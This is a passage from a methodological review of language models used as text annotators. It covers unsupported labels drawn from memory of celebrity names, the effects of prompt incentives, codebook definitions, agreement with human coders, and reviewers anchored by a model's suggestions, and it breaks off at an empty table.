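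Of Luna's 359 unsupported labels, 354 were true of the celebrity, and the share was similar for occupations (163 of 167), age brackets (124 of 125) and countries (all 67). All three models would have scored perfectly on a test that used only conflicting texts. One plausible reason is that models can fill in a field from memory when the text gives no answer, and a conflicting text gives an answer for every field.

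The control names are good evidence that the labels came from memory of particular people. Names that shared only a first name or surname with a celebrity produced no remembered labels, and near misses produced them about 1% of the time. Wang and Song also point out that Luna supplied no remembered occupations for the 14 celebrities it had failed to recognise. That is weaker evidence, because at a rate of 17% a group of 14 would show none by chance about 7% of the time. The effect was much larger for people with steady public attention (30.7 points) than for those whose page views came in a one-month spike (7.3 points).

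Luna overreached by recording the label as something the text establishes. Although the name is part of the text, the label also depends on an assumption about which Sheryl Crow the writer meant and on a fact that appears nowhere in the text. A newspaper reader who sees the name would reasonably take her to be the singer, and would often be right. A codebook could allow annotators to use both the assumption and the outside fact, but the prompt in this experiment did not.

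### Gender inferred from names

Despite their otherwise clean record, Claude and Gemini sometimes assigned a gender when the text did not state one. These silent texts repeated the person's name instead of using pronouns, so the name was the only clue. Across all names, famous and invented, Luna assigned a gender in about 32% of silent texts, Claude in 14% and Gemini in 7%.

Memory of a particular person cannot explain most of this, because the models also assigned genders to invented people. Claude did so 17% of the time for invented people and 22% for celebrities, while Gemini did so 10% of the time for invented people and 2% for celebrities. Wang and Song treat these labels as inferences from naming conventions and leave them out of their main results, including the count of 359.

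Whether gender inferences from first names are errors depends on the codebook. Many readers would accept "Sheryl" as evidence that someone is a woman, but fewer would infer a gender from "Alex". A codebook that includes gender should state whether a first name counts as evidence, because models will otherwise apply their own rules, which differed among the three models here.

### Threats and rewards in the prompt

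Managers of human coders often stress accuracy or warn against careless work. Wang and Song tested how such instructions affect a model by adding a sentence or two to the same prompt. One version told the model to work fast. Another warned that experts would check the labels and added, "Annotators with low accuracy are removed from the project." A third promised a bonus for every specific label, but none for "cannot determine".

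The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on silent texts. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model gave the remembered label with a celebrity's name and with an invented one.

| Added instruction | Occupation | Age bracket | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work fast | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat of removal for low accuracy | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
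| Bonus for specific labels | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

For occupation, the threat added 8.7 points (confidence interval 5.6 to 11.8) and the bonus added 12.4 points (9.4 to 15.5). Both increases persisted among the 695 celebrities that Wang and Song had set aside. Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points throughout. None of the added sentences made any model override a conflicting text more than 0.1% of the time.

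Luna gave more answers when the prompt offered a bonus for answering, which is unsurprising. The threat is more troubling because a careful researcher might write something like it in good faith.

### Why a demand for accuracy can backfire

A model can take "accuracy" to mean truth instead of support in the text, which makes supplying the remembered label a good strategy.

A scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this easy to see. The rule sets a threshold *τ* between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − *τ*, a wrong answer loses *τ*, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

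*p*(1 − *τ*) − (1 − *p*)*τ* = *p* − *τ*

Answering is therefore better than abstaining whenever *p* is greater than *τ*. Asking only for correct answers, with no penalty for mistakes and no credit for abstaining, effectively sets *τ* to zero, so any guess with some chance of being correct is better than abstaining.

A natural remedy is to penalise errors. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses prompts that do this, including one in which a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" earns zero. Under that rule, answering has a positive expected score only above 75% confidence. But such a penalty would not have stopped Luna from giving remembered labels if it interpreted "correct" as "true". About 98% of those labels were true, so even with *τ* at 0.85 each would earn about 0.13 on average, compared with zero for abstaining. If "correct" means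 supported by the text, any substantive label loses 0.85 when the text doesn't support one. For celebrities, the definition of a correct label therefore matters more than the size of the penalty.

Penalties can also be too small to discourage guessing. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the right answer from multiple-choice questions, so that abstaining is the best response, much as it is when a text lacks the information an annotator is asked for. The prompt still offers four points for a correct answer and, in one version, deducts one point for a wrong one. A model that does not know that the right answer is missing would raise its expected score by guessing whenever it gives an option more than a 20% chance of being correct.

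Wang and Song favour the explanation that Luna equates quality with truth. Luna's unsupported labels rose from 359 to 617 under the threat, and 97.6% of them were still true, which is consistent with that explanation. But the experiment doesn't settle this, because telling Luna to work fast also made it assign gender more often, in 42% of texts that didn't specify gender instead of 32%. That instruction does not mention accuracy, so some of the threat's effect may come from pressure of any kind. A threat that defined accuracy as agreement with the text would test the explanation directly. Wang and Song recommend that definition for annotation prompts but did not try it in the experiment.

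### Ratings that leave no room to abstain

Wang and Song next had the models screen job applicants. Some notes about the applicants consisted almost entirely of irrelevant details, for example that the person baked bread and had adopted a dog called Biscuit. The models used only the note to rate each applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10. Unlike the fields for occupation and age, the rating had no "cannot determine" option.

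The models handled the lack of evidence differently. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5. Gemini gave unknown applicants the lowest score almost every time, averaging 1.08, while Luna averaged 4.70. For notes like these, the scores mostly reflect what a model does when it has to fill in a field, even though they look like measurements.

Giving the applicant a celebrity's name raised the average rating by 0.28 points for Gemini and 0.22 for Luna, and had no effect on Claude's ratings. Gemini's increase persisted among the celebrities that Wang and Song had set aside. Luna's shrank to 0.15 in that group and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so it remains unconfirmed. These shifts are small on a ten-point scale, but the scores were whole numbers, so an average rise of 0.28 means some applicants gained at least a full point from their name alone.

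Gemini never supplied a remembered occupation and reliably abstained when it could, but the name still affected its judgment when it had to give a number. A model that passes a test on categories may therefore still overreach when it rates on a scale.

Luna's answers also changed when the note added that the applicant had once briefly met a celebrity at an airport. Its leadership rating rose by 0.19 points for sparse notes but fell by 0.25 points for detailed ones. Its estimate of the applicant's income also rose, although the detailed notes described that income as modest.

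### What the safeguards achieved and cost

Wang and Song tried three remedies. The namesake reminder adds to the prompt a warning that the person may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. Name masking replaces each name with a placeholder before the model sees the text. The paired check labels every text twice, with and without the name, and flags any difference.

The reminder and the masking both reduced Luna's remembered occupations, ages and countries to zero in texts that did not support them. Neither noticeably harmed these labels when the text did support them, and accuracy stayed at 99% or above. But the reminder lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts whose pronouns indicated it. Wang and Song attribute this to excessive caution, but abstentions rose by only 3.2 points, from 8.0% to 11.2%, so more than half of the lost accuracy must have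 come from wrong labels, which they do not explain.

Masking raised gender accuracy to 100% for all three models, apparently because it left pronouns as the only clue. But masking requires software that reliably finds names, removes information that a study of identity may need, and is unsuitable when the task is to identify who the text is about. The reminder is also unsuitable for some real texts, since it would be false in a news story about the real Sheryl Crow.

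The paired check flagged 12.5% of Luna's items, 6.3% of Claude's and 1.6% of Gemini's, with false alarms on no more than 1% of the texts that supported a label. Using the masked label whenever the two differed raised Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. The check doubles the number of model calls. It caught every remembered label because masking worked in this experiment, but it would miss an error that appears in both versions, such as an annotator wrongly labeling the choir post "depressed" whether or not it saw the author's name.

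### From invented notes to real sentences

The share of unsupported labels in a working dataset depends partly on how many of its texts are silent texts about celebrities, so the 17-point effect is not an estimate of that share. If one text in a hundred were of this kind, the same rate would produce an unsupported occupation in about 0.17% of the dataset. The effect could be larger or smaller in ordinary posts, which are longer than these invented ones and often contain partial hints. The figures are too low in one respect, because Wang and Song counted a remembered label only if it exactly matched the Wikidata entry.

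Famous names also test only for overreach that comes from a model's memory of the author. A model can label the choir post "depressed" without any such memory, based on an assumption about people who give up a hobby. The experiment also did not cover health or political views.

Wang and Song also collected only one response to each prompt, so Luna's 17% could mean that it always supplies the occupation for certain celebrities, or that it occasionally does so for all of them.

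Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, avoided some of these limits. They asked four models, all older than Luna, to label the stance of 200 real statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. They presented each statement with no party name and with the name of each of four parties, and ran every prompt ten times. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might therefore be attributed to the Greens or to the far-right Freedom Party.

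Adding the Freedom Party's name made a negative label 17.2 percentage points more likely, and adding the Greens' name made a positive label 13.9 points more likely. Chance variation can't explain these shifts, because the labels were fairly stable over the ten runs, and almost perfectly stable for the two Llama models. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also affected the models' labels, whereas ten human coders in an earlier experiment with the same statements had reacted only to the Freedom Party's and the Greens' names.

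A party's name can be legitimate context, since "objective" may well mean something different in a Freedom Party manifesto. But the shift persisted when Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to disregard party labels, and using the party's reputation after that instruction breaks the rules of the task. The namesake reminder, by contrast, worked completely. The difference may be due to newer models, or a name that changes how a sentence reads may be harder to ignore than one that only brings a fact to mind.

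### Changing the definition

A model can also overreach by applying its own definition of a category instead of the codebook's. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compare the definitions of "protest" in four codebooks that political scientists and developers use. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, online protests and strikes. Another has no minimum size and includes both violence and online protests. A report that angry young people smashed shop windows could therefore count as a protest in one dataset and not in another. Human coders tend to ask which definition applies, for example whether strikes count, but a model will usually produce a plausible label without asking, even if the prompt contains only the word "protest".

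A model may not use the full definition even when it is supplied. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested this with a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. They added a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added to the document a sentence about supporting elephants. They tested the four combinations of including or omitting the rule and the sentence. A model that follows the codebook should reject the label only when both are present. The two models in this test, with seven and eight billion parameters, did poorly. They also did worse when the labels had neutral names such as "LABEL_1", which suggests that they had been relying on the names' familiar meanings. In another of the paper's datasets, one of the models labelled support for education funding as support for welfare, although the welfare definition explicitly excluded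 education.

Those models are now old and small, so the results are mainly of historical interest. A follow-up by He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, used four models of similar size. The study concerns reports of what one political actor did to another. Its codebook draws fine distinctions. For example, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one after negotiations as yielding.

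More detailed guidance improved the models' labels. Their average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with examples and rules for difficult cases. But when He, Brandt and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy barely moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%, so an analyst who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes.

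They also swapped the label names, so that the definition of a protest, for instance, appeared under "mobilize". With the fullest codebook, F1 fell to 0.081. But parts of the prompt still used the old names, so the models had contradictory instructions, and the result can't show how much of the failure came from ignoring the definitions.

Models do sometimes respond to a change of definition. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models, some of them much larger, label comments as toxic, hateful or offensive, but replaced each dataset's own definition with one from another dataset. Their plain-language summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of a player who tells another "you are awful at this". A definition written for online games might count that as toxic, but a hate-speech definition would not, because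 the insult does not target a protected group. Narrow definitions lowered the share of comments that the models labelled positive by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones mostly raised it, by up to 13 points. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, so users could not tell from it that a definition was wrong for the task.

A model can respond to a definition and still apply it incorrectly. Casanova and colleagues first gave models only the name of the category, then added definitions, examples or automatically improved prompts. These additions corrected 34.8% of the original errors. They corrected 51.8% of the errors a model had made with 60–70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%. Models also did better when their own explanation of a term like "toxic" was already close to the dataset's definition. This suggests that the choice of model matters when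 a codebook uses a common word in an unusual sense.

Some of the persistent errors may be correct labels, because the reference labels do not always follow the datasets' own definitions closely. With a hate-speech definition written for comments on Fox News stories, the models averaged 82.6% accuracy, slightly above the 82.0% they averaged with each dataset's own definition. A high accuracy score therefore does not show which definition a model applied.

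## Comparisons with human coders

The experimenters wrote the texts in the name experiments, so they knew the correct labels. Posts, interviews and lesson transcripts have no known correct labels, so researchers compare a model's labels with those of trained people. If people who know the codebook find too little evidence for a diagnosis and a model gives one anyway, the model has probably overreached. But people make mistakes too, so how they arrived at their labels also matters.

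### Why a student got the answer wrong

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, compared three models with two researchers on transcripts of online maths lessons. In each segment a student had given a wrong answer, and the annotator had to decide why. The lessons came from Third Space Learning, a tutoring company whose codebook lists five kinds of error:

- uncertainty: the student says they don't know, or reports a technical problem
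- misattribution: the student uses numbers from a different problem
- operator selection: the student multiplies, say, when the problem calls for division
- conceptual gap: the student has a wrong mathematical idea, such as that zero times a number equals that number
- procedural slip: the student uses the right method but makes a mistake in carrying it out

Annotators check these in order and choose the first that fits. They use a sixth label, "not applicable", to abstain when the transcript has too little information to diagnose the answer.

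The two researchers labelled more than 500 practice instances between them, then separately labelled 100 new segments. They disagreed on 29 and settled these by going back to the transcript and the codebook, without seeing the models' output. In the final reference labels, 45 segments were conceptual gaps and 21 were "not applicable".

The models were Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI. All three received the full codebook, the dialogue up to the student's answer and 17 worked examples. Each model labelled every segment three times, and its most frequent answer counted as its label.

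| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before discussion | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and the reference labels | 0.524 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the reference labels | 0.559 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the reference labels | 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the three models and the reference labels | 0.568 |
| Pairs of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |

Each model agreed with the reference labels about as often as the two researchers had agreed with each other, so by that measure alone a model seems comparable to a third human coder. But the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with the reference labels. Like the Chapmans' clinicians, they could independently make the same mistakes.

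The models differed most clearly from the researchers in how often they abstained. The researchers withheld a diagnosis on 21% of segments, and the models on 9 to 10%. When a model chose "not applicable", it was right 87% of the time. The models therefore seem to have understood the label, but they used it too rarely. On the segments that the researchers judged impossible to diagnose, the models abstained 40% of the time and answered "conceptual gap" 35% of the time.

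In one of these segments, a student working through a division says that 6 divided by 2 is 3, starts the next step, and mentions carrying a 2, and then the transcript marks the speech as unclear. A reader can't tell from this what the final answer was or what caused the mistake. The researchers chose "not applicable", while all three models chose "conceptual gap".

Cohn and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias towards conceptual gaps. The 35% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Of the 79 segments that the researchers diagnosed, 45 (57%) were conceptual gaps. Of the diagnoses that the models wrongly gave to undiagnosable segments, about 58% were conceptual gaps (35 in every 60). A model that spread its diagnoses across these segments in the usual proportions would produce about the same figure. The models also labelled procedural slips as conceptual gaps 61% of the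 time, which suggests a specific bias, but the sample contained only six slips. The evidence that the models diagnosed too readily is stronger, because each model abstained too rarely by a statistically significant margin.

### What a majority vote can remove

A natural response to unreliable models is to use several and take the majority label. This works if the models make different mistakes. Suppose that three models each get 30% of yes-or-no items wrong, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens on

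3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

of items. If the models all fail on the same items, the majority is wrong on 30%, and the vote has achieved nothing. In the tutoring study the majority label scored 0.568, slightly below Gemini alone. A vote would have confirmed the diagnosis of the cut-off answer unanimously.

More capable models may not help either. When Cohn and colleagues repeated the test with the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash at its highest reasoning setting, agreement with the reference was almost unchanged, at 0.594.

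Some of the agreement between models can be explained without assuming that they share an error. Taking the most frequent of three answers removes random variation from each model's labels, while each researcher labelled a segment only once. Two people who each combined three independent readings might also have agreed more often. When the dispute is between a slip and a gap, the models' shared reading could sometimes be right, since the researchers themselves disagreed on 29 segments. A shared reading is hard to defend, however, when it includes an answer that the transcript doesn't contain.

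The sample was small, with only 100 segments. The confidence interval for Gemini's agreement with the reference runs from 0.464 to 0.709, which slightly overlaps the interval for agreement among all three models, 0.671 to 0.854 on a related measure. Cohn and colleagues also chose many segments from the classes that were hardest to tell apart, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary lessons. They had first discarded 22.9% of the segments they drew, mostly because software had confused the speakers or failed to locate the wrong answer reliably. A company that skipped this step would probably have more undiagnosable segments in its data, and the models' tendency not to abstain would do more damage there.

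### Interviews with refugee parents

A tutoring codebook requires a single diagnosis, but coders in interview research more often mark every theme in a passage, so overreach shows up as too many marks. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, studied interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. Their codes distinguished, for example, between religious aspirations, secular aspirations, and concrete ambitions such as a particular job.

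Ashwin and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 for 19 of the codes. The prompts were strict. For example, the models were told to assign the code for religious aspirations only if the parent explicitly voiced such a hope, and to ignore religious activities the child had already taken up. Each prompt included four worked examples with reasons.

All three models still assigned most of the codes too often, and they overused some codes more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, but in GPT-3.5's labels the ratio was about 3. Anyone relying on those labels would have greatly overestimated how much more common secular aspirations were among these parents.

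Not every surplus label shows a tendency to read too much into a text. Many of the codes were rare, and even an annotator with no preference for "yes" over "no" will over-assign a rare code. Suppose that a code applies to 3 answers in 100 and an annotator gets 5% of answers wrong, whether or not the code applies. It will wrongly assign the code to about 4.9 of the other 97 answers and miss about 0.2 of the 3, so it will mark nearly 8 answers instead of 3. *Double Triangle Annotation* reports that Pangakis and Wolken observed high recall and low precision in annotator models, and the same arithmetic may account for some of that pattern.

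It cannot easily explain the second finding of Ashwin and colleagues. For many of the codes, the models' mistakes were statistically associated with characteristics of the interviewee and the family, including refugee status, education, income and the sex of the eldest child. Random mistakes tend to blur a real difference between two groups, but they don't normally create or reverse one.

For example, according to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambition more often than their hosts did, and the sex of the child made no significant difference. In GPT-3.5's labels, the difference between refugees and hosts disappeared, with the estimate slightly reversed, and parents appeared significantly more likely to have low ambitions for a son. A researcher could have published that last result, but when Ashwin and colleagues enlarged the sample by another method, they found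 a marginally significant effect in the opposite direction.

That other method trained small classifiers on the sociologists' labels. The classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.542, compared with 0.414 for GPT-3.5, and their errors were associated with interviewees' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes. The comparison slightly favored the classifiers, because they had learned from the same coders whose labels served as the reference and would have picked up those coders' habits, good and bad, while GPT-3.5 had only the prompt. GPT-3.5 also worked from machine translations and saw one question and answer at a time, so some passages may have lost the context that made their meaning clear.

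These models are several generations old, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Ashwin and colleagues kept the main conclusion in the 2025 journal version. Their test remains the most relevant part of the study. It measures both how many errors there are and whether they differ between groups of people. A dataset can be 97% accurate overall and still have most of its errors in one group.

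### Context that is not in the sentence

Annotators at the language-learning company Duolingo described from experience what went wrong in individual cases, which counts of surplus labels don't show. For *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of short sentences in 11 languages, each labelled for what it indicates about a fictional speaker. The nine possible attributes include male, female, elderly, parent and vegetarian. Duolingo uses such labels to avoid giving an app character a line that doesn't suit them. "My grandchildren are playing a lot" indicates an elderly speaker, while most sentences could come from anybody.

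The annotators reported two recurring faults in the models' labels. The models relied on surface words, for example by labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentions somebody's "mom". They also inferred relationships or intentions that the sentence does not support, which Gao and colleagues call context hallucination. Context hallucination is overreach almost by definition, while relying on surface words is closer to misreading, although the result in the dataset is the same. The annotators gave impressions without counts, so their reports illustrate how models overreach but not how often.

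Duolingo's human annotators had overreached too. They first labelled the data using brief, general definitions. Gao and colleagues then wrote more detailed rules and had part of the data labelled again. The new gender labels matched the old ones almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) but hardly at all in English and Chinese (below 0.1). The low figures exaggerate the problem, because the relabelled sentences included many on which a model and the original annotator had disagreed. Still, the large differences between languages arose because annotators had different habits in inferring gender. One recurring question was whether to infer a speaker's gender from their partner's. Under the revised rules, annotators can infer from "My wife is smart" that the speaker is an adult, but they can't infer the speaker's gender.

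Detailed rules often helped the models also. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 for "meat-eater" fell from 0.83 to 0.24. But for the label "serious", which covers themes such as death, illness and crime, three of the four models did slightly better without the rules.

Gao and colleagues report that models found labels that people had missed. In the relabelled sentences, the original annotators' positive labels were almost always right, but for most attributes they had found only around half of the sentences that deserved one. They had missed, for example, an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which now carries the label "vegetarian". That correction is debatable, because the speaker could be a vegetarian inspecting a plate or a cook who has vegetarian guests. Duolingo's codebook allows labels based on what a sentence implies as well as what it states, so the label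 may be legitimate there, but under a stricter codebook it would be an unsupported inference by the model.

### Models that label too little

This does not mean that models always infer too much. Abusive language is a good test because the harm from both kinds of error is familiar. Abuse can go undetected, or someone can be wrongly accused of it. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) ran three small open models, each with seven billion parameters, on standard datasets of human-labelled tweets.

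| Model | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr missed nearly three-quarters of the offensive tweets and rarely flagged an inoffensive one. Mistral and Qwen labeled more than half of the non-hateful tweets as hateful. When labeling offensiveness, however, both missed a larger share of the offensive tweets than they wrongly flagged of the inoffensive ones. Whether a model is more prone to missing tweets or to wrongly flagging them therefore depends on the label as well as the model.

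Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, which is the correct proportion, but only because two kinds of error cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the rest as hateful. A researcher who checked only the total would not have detected these errors.

On a third task, labeling the tweet author's stance on abortion, all three models assigned a stance too rarely, judged by the reference labels. Those labels put 67.5% of the tweets against abortion. Mistral and Qwen put 43.9% against and Zephyr 27.9%, and the models labeled many of the remaining tweets "none". This is the opposite of what happened in the tutoring study. These labels may not all be wrong, though. If the original coders inferred opposition from, say, a biblical quotation, "none" would sometimes be the better-grounded label. Kotte counts every departure from the reference as an error and did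 not re-examine the tweets.

Rewording the prompt did not fix the errors. Kotte tried telling the model that it was a responsible assistant committed to avoiding harm or a mere text-classification function, and also tried letting it reason briefly first. Each change helped in some cases and hurt in others. For Mistral, the estimated share of tweets against abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the wording, and every estimate was well below the reference.

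Differences in training may explain why the models differ. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhang. In that study, two models trained mainly to follow instructions, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, flagged too little content as abusive, while two further trained on human preferences, LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, flagged too much. Zhang attributes the first result to mostly negative training examples and the second to safety training that made the models cautious. Zephyr fits this explanation poorly, because it missed most offensive tweets despite heavy training on preferences. Kotte cautions that the three models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

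Over-labelling can also have causes other than overreach. Kotte's prompts named the labels but did not define them, so Mistral may have read the tweets correctly and applied a broader idea of hate speech than the original coders did. If so, the remedy would be a better codebook, as with the competing definitions of "protest". All of these models are old or small, so the evidence supports only the limited conclusion that annotator models can err in either direction. A user has to measure which way a particular model leans on a particular label, because a blanket instruction to be more cautious can make a model worse, as it would have with Zephyr.

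### Errors in the human labels

So far, the reference labels have mostly been assumed to be correct. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested that assumption on four well-known datasets. In all four, annotators decide whether a statement is consistent with a source text, which is close to judging whether a text supports a label.

Nahum and colleagues had a group of models label 160 examples from each dataset. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two experts judged the example without seeing either. They concluded that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. In one case, the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" was originally labeled inconsistent with a source text that described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

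The experts agreed only moderately at first, with a kappa of 0.486, which rose to 0.851 after they discussed their differences. Ordinary crowd workers who labelled some of the same material barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.074. GPT-4's accuracy was 73% against the original labels and 83% against the corrected ones. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, fell from second of nine models on the original labels to eighth on the corrected ones. It had been trained on original labels from the same datasets, so it may have learned some of their mistakes.

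Many apparent errors by models are therefore errors by people. The size of the correction is less certain, because the method could raise the models' score but not lower it. Experts reviewed an example only when the models disagreed with the original label, so examples that the models and the original annotators had both got wrong still counted as correct. Because there were only two possible labels, the experts either kept the original label, which left the score unchanged, or switched to the models' answer, which raised it.

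*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) checked 31 disputed labels for one model and 35 for another, but calls it premature to conclude much about the models' true accuracy without knowing how often the annotators and models were wrong together. This gap matters for overreach because a check of disputed labels misses any unsupported inference that both a coder and a model find natural. A fair check has to include some of the labels on which they agree.

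Another approach is to have people judge individual annotations without knowing whether a person or a model made them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) did this for a task in which annotators mark faulty or manipulative passages in a text. The reviewers judged 49.5% of 216 model annotations and 45.3% of 108 human annotations fully correct. Under the strict measure, the models' correct annotations covered only 24% of the same characters as the human ones, so a conventional comparison would have marked many of them as wrong. When about half of the annotations from both models and people are not fully correct, agreement with one set of human labels is weak evidence of quality.

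### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

Neither source of labels is reliable alone, so many projects have a model propose labels and a person approve or correct them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used an experiment with 410 crowd workers to test whether the person's review is an independent check.

The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. The codebook had 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text identified as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the screen.

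Of the labels that GPT-4 proposed, 40% got majority support from people who had not seen the proposals, compared with 81% to 87% from people who had. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect. The share of suggested labels that all five people accepted rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The change went well beyond borderline details. Unaided workers found only four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccination decision on data. Workers who saw text suggestions applied that label 19 times, as often as the label for wanting to get back to normal, which unaided workers had found in 16 excerpts. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, its average F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the unaided labels. The model appeared to have improved greatly because the reference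 labels now included its own answers.

The workers failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, and they took no less time over each excerpt, so they were not simply careless. They also reported more confidence in their work with suggestions. Most of them probably read the excerpt and found the suggested label reasonable. A reviewer who sees "depressed" next to the choir post can accept it as plausible without having to come up with the idea.

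Some of the added labels may have been improvements. The unaided workers may have overlooked things, as Duolingo's annotators had, and a suggestion can draw attention to a sentence that supports a label. The experiment can't separate such cases from deference to the model, because it has no reference beyond the crowd's own labels. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the other model in the study, agreed with each other more (an F1 of 0.62) than either agreed with the unaided crowd (0.47 and 0.44), the same pattern as in the tutoring study. Whether or not the added labels were improvements, workers who approved them after seeing the model's suggestions were not judging independently.

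A smaller test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found less of an effect. Two annotators judged the sentiment and emotion of short texts, first with a model's labels in front of them and then without. Agreement fell only slightly when they worked without the labels, and the work took about 50% longer, so the project went back to reviewing the model's labels. With two people and 40 texts in the first phase, the test could have missed a sizeable effect. The annotators also had no definitions to apply. They relied on intuition about how a general reader would react, and a model's guess about that may well be close to a person's. The test does show why projects have people review a model's labels, since independent judgment takes longer for at least some tasks.

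Schroeder and colleagues used crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task. Trained experts might resist suggestions better, but that needs testing, because clinicians readily accepted the associations in their manuals. Gao and colleagues avoided the question by having annotators make their own judgment before they saw the model's. *Double Triangle Annotation* describes a compromise that takes less work, in which reviewers choose between two conflicting outputs. This gives reviewers a reason to return to the text only where the outputs differ, so they would have no such reason if both models diagnosed the cut-off division answer as a conceptual gap.

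## Checks against what authors say about themselves

Human reviewers who work independently of a model cannot settle every label. When a label describes a private state, such as an emotion or an intention, they have to guess it from the same words as the model. If three reviewers mark the choir post "sad", this shows that readers think its author is sad, but all three could be wrong.

Better agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels are true of the writer. Buechel and Hahn (2017), in *Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts*, compared emotion labels from the reader's, the writer's and the text's point of view. According to *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), annotators agreed more when they took the reader's point of view. A project that words its question to get the highest kappa could therefore measure how readers react. A stronger check is to ask the writers, or to compare the labels with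 recorded facts such as a writer's age.

### Buyers and the people who read their reviews

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, used 1,400 reviews by people who had recently bought something expensive. The buyers rated their own emotions, their appraisals of the experience (such as how fair it was or who was responsible for it), and their intentions to recommend the product or buy it again. Then 365 trained crowd workers read the reviews and rated the same things, with two workers for each review.

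The readers' ratings of intentions correlated with the writers' own at 0.47, so they accounted for about 22% (0.47²) of the variation in what writers reported. Among the appraisals, readers came closest on pleasantness, fairness and whether the purchase served the buyer's goals, and did worst on how far circumstances were responsible. More ratings were also missing for questions about the responsibility of circumstances or other people, perhaps because some readers declined to guess. Yeo and Jaidka don't report whether readers tended to overstate or understate what writers felt, and the correlations can't show it.

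They also trained small classifiers to predict whether a writer intended to recommend the product. Classifiers trained on the readers' ratings were right 63% to 64% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% for those trained on the writers' own. For one appraisal, how expected the experience was, classifiers instead predicted the readers' ratings better than the writers' (F1 of 0.57 and 0.49). Yeo and Jaidka suggest that expectedness is hard to express in text. If so, readers were guessing from cues that a classifier could learn, and its score is weak evidence of what the writers expected.

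The paper's abstract also reports effects on readers' behaviour, but the evidence for these is thin. Readers rated how helpful and trustworthy each review was, and classifiers predicted those ratings with about 60% accuracy. These results don't show that misreading a writer changed what any reader did.

### Language models against the writers' own labels

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, ran the same test on language models. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who chose the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled each post. The table compares each group's majority vote with the writers' own labels, averaged across emotions.

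| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
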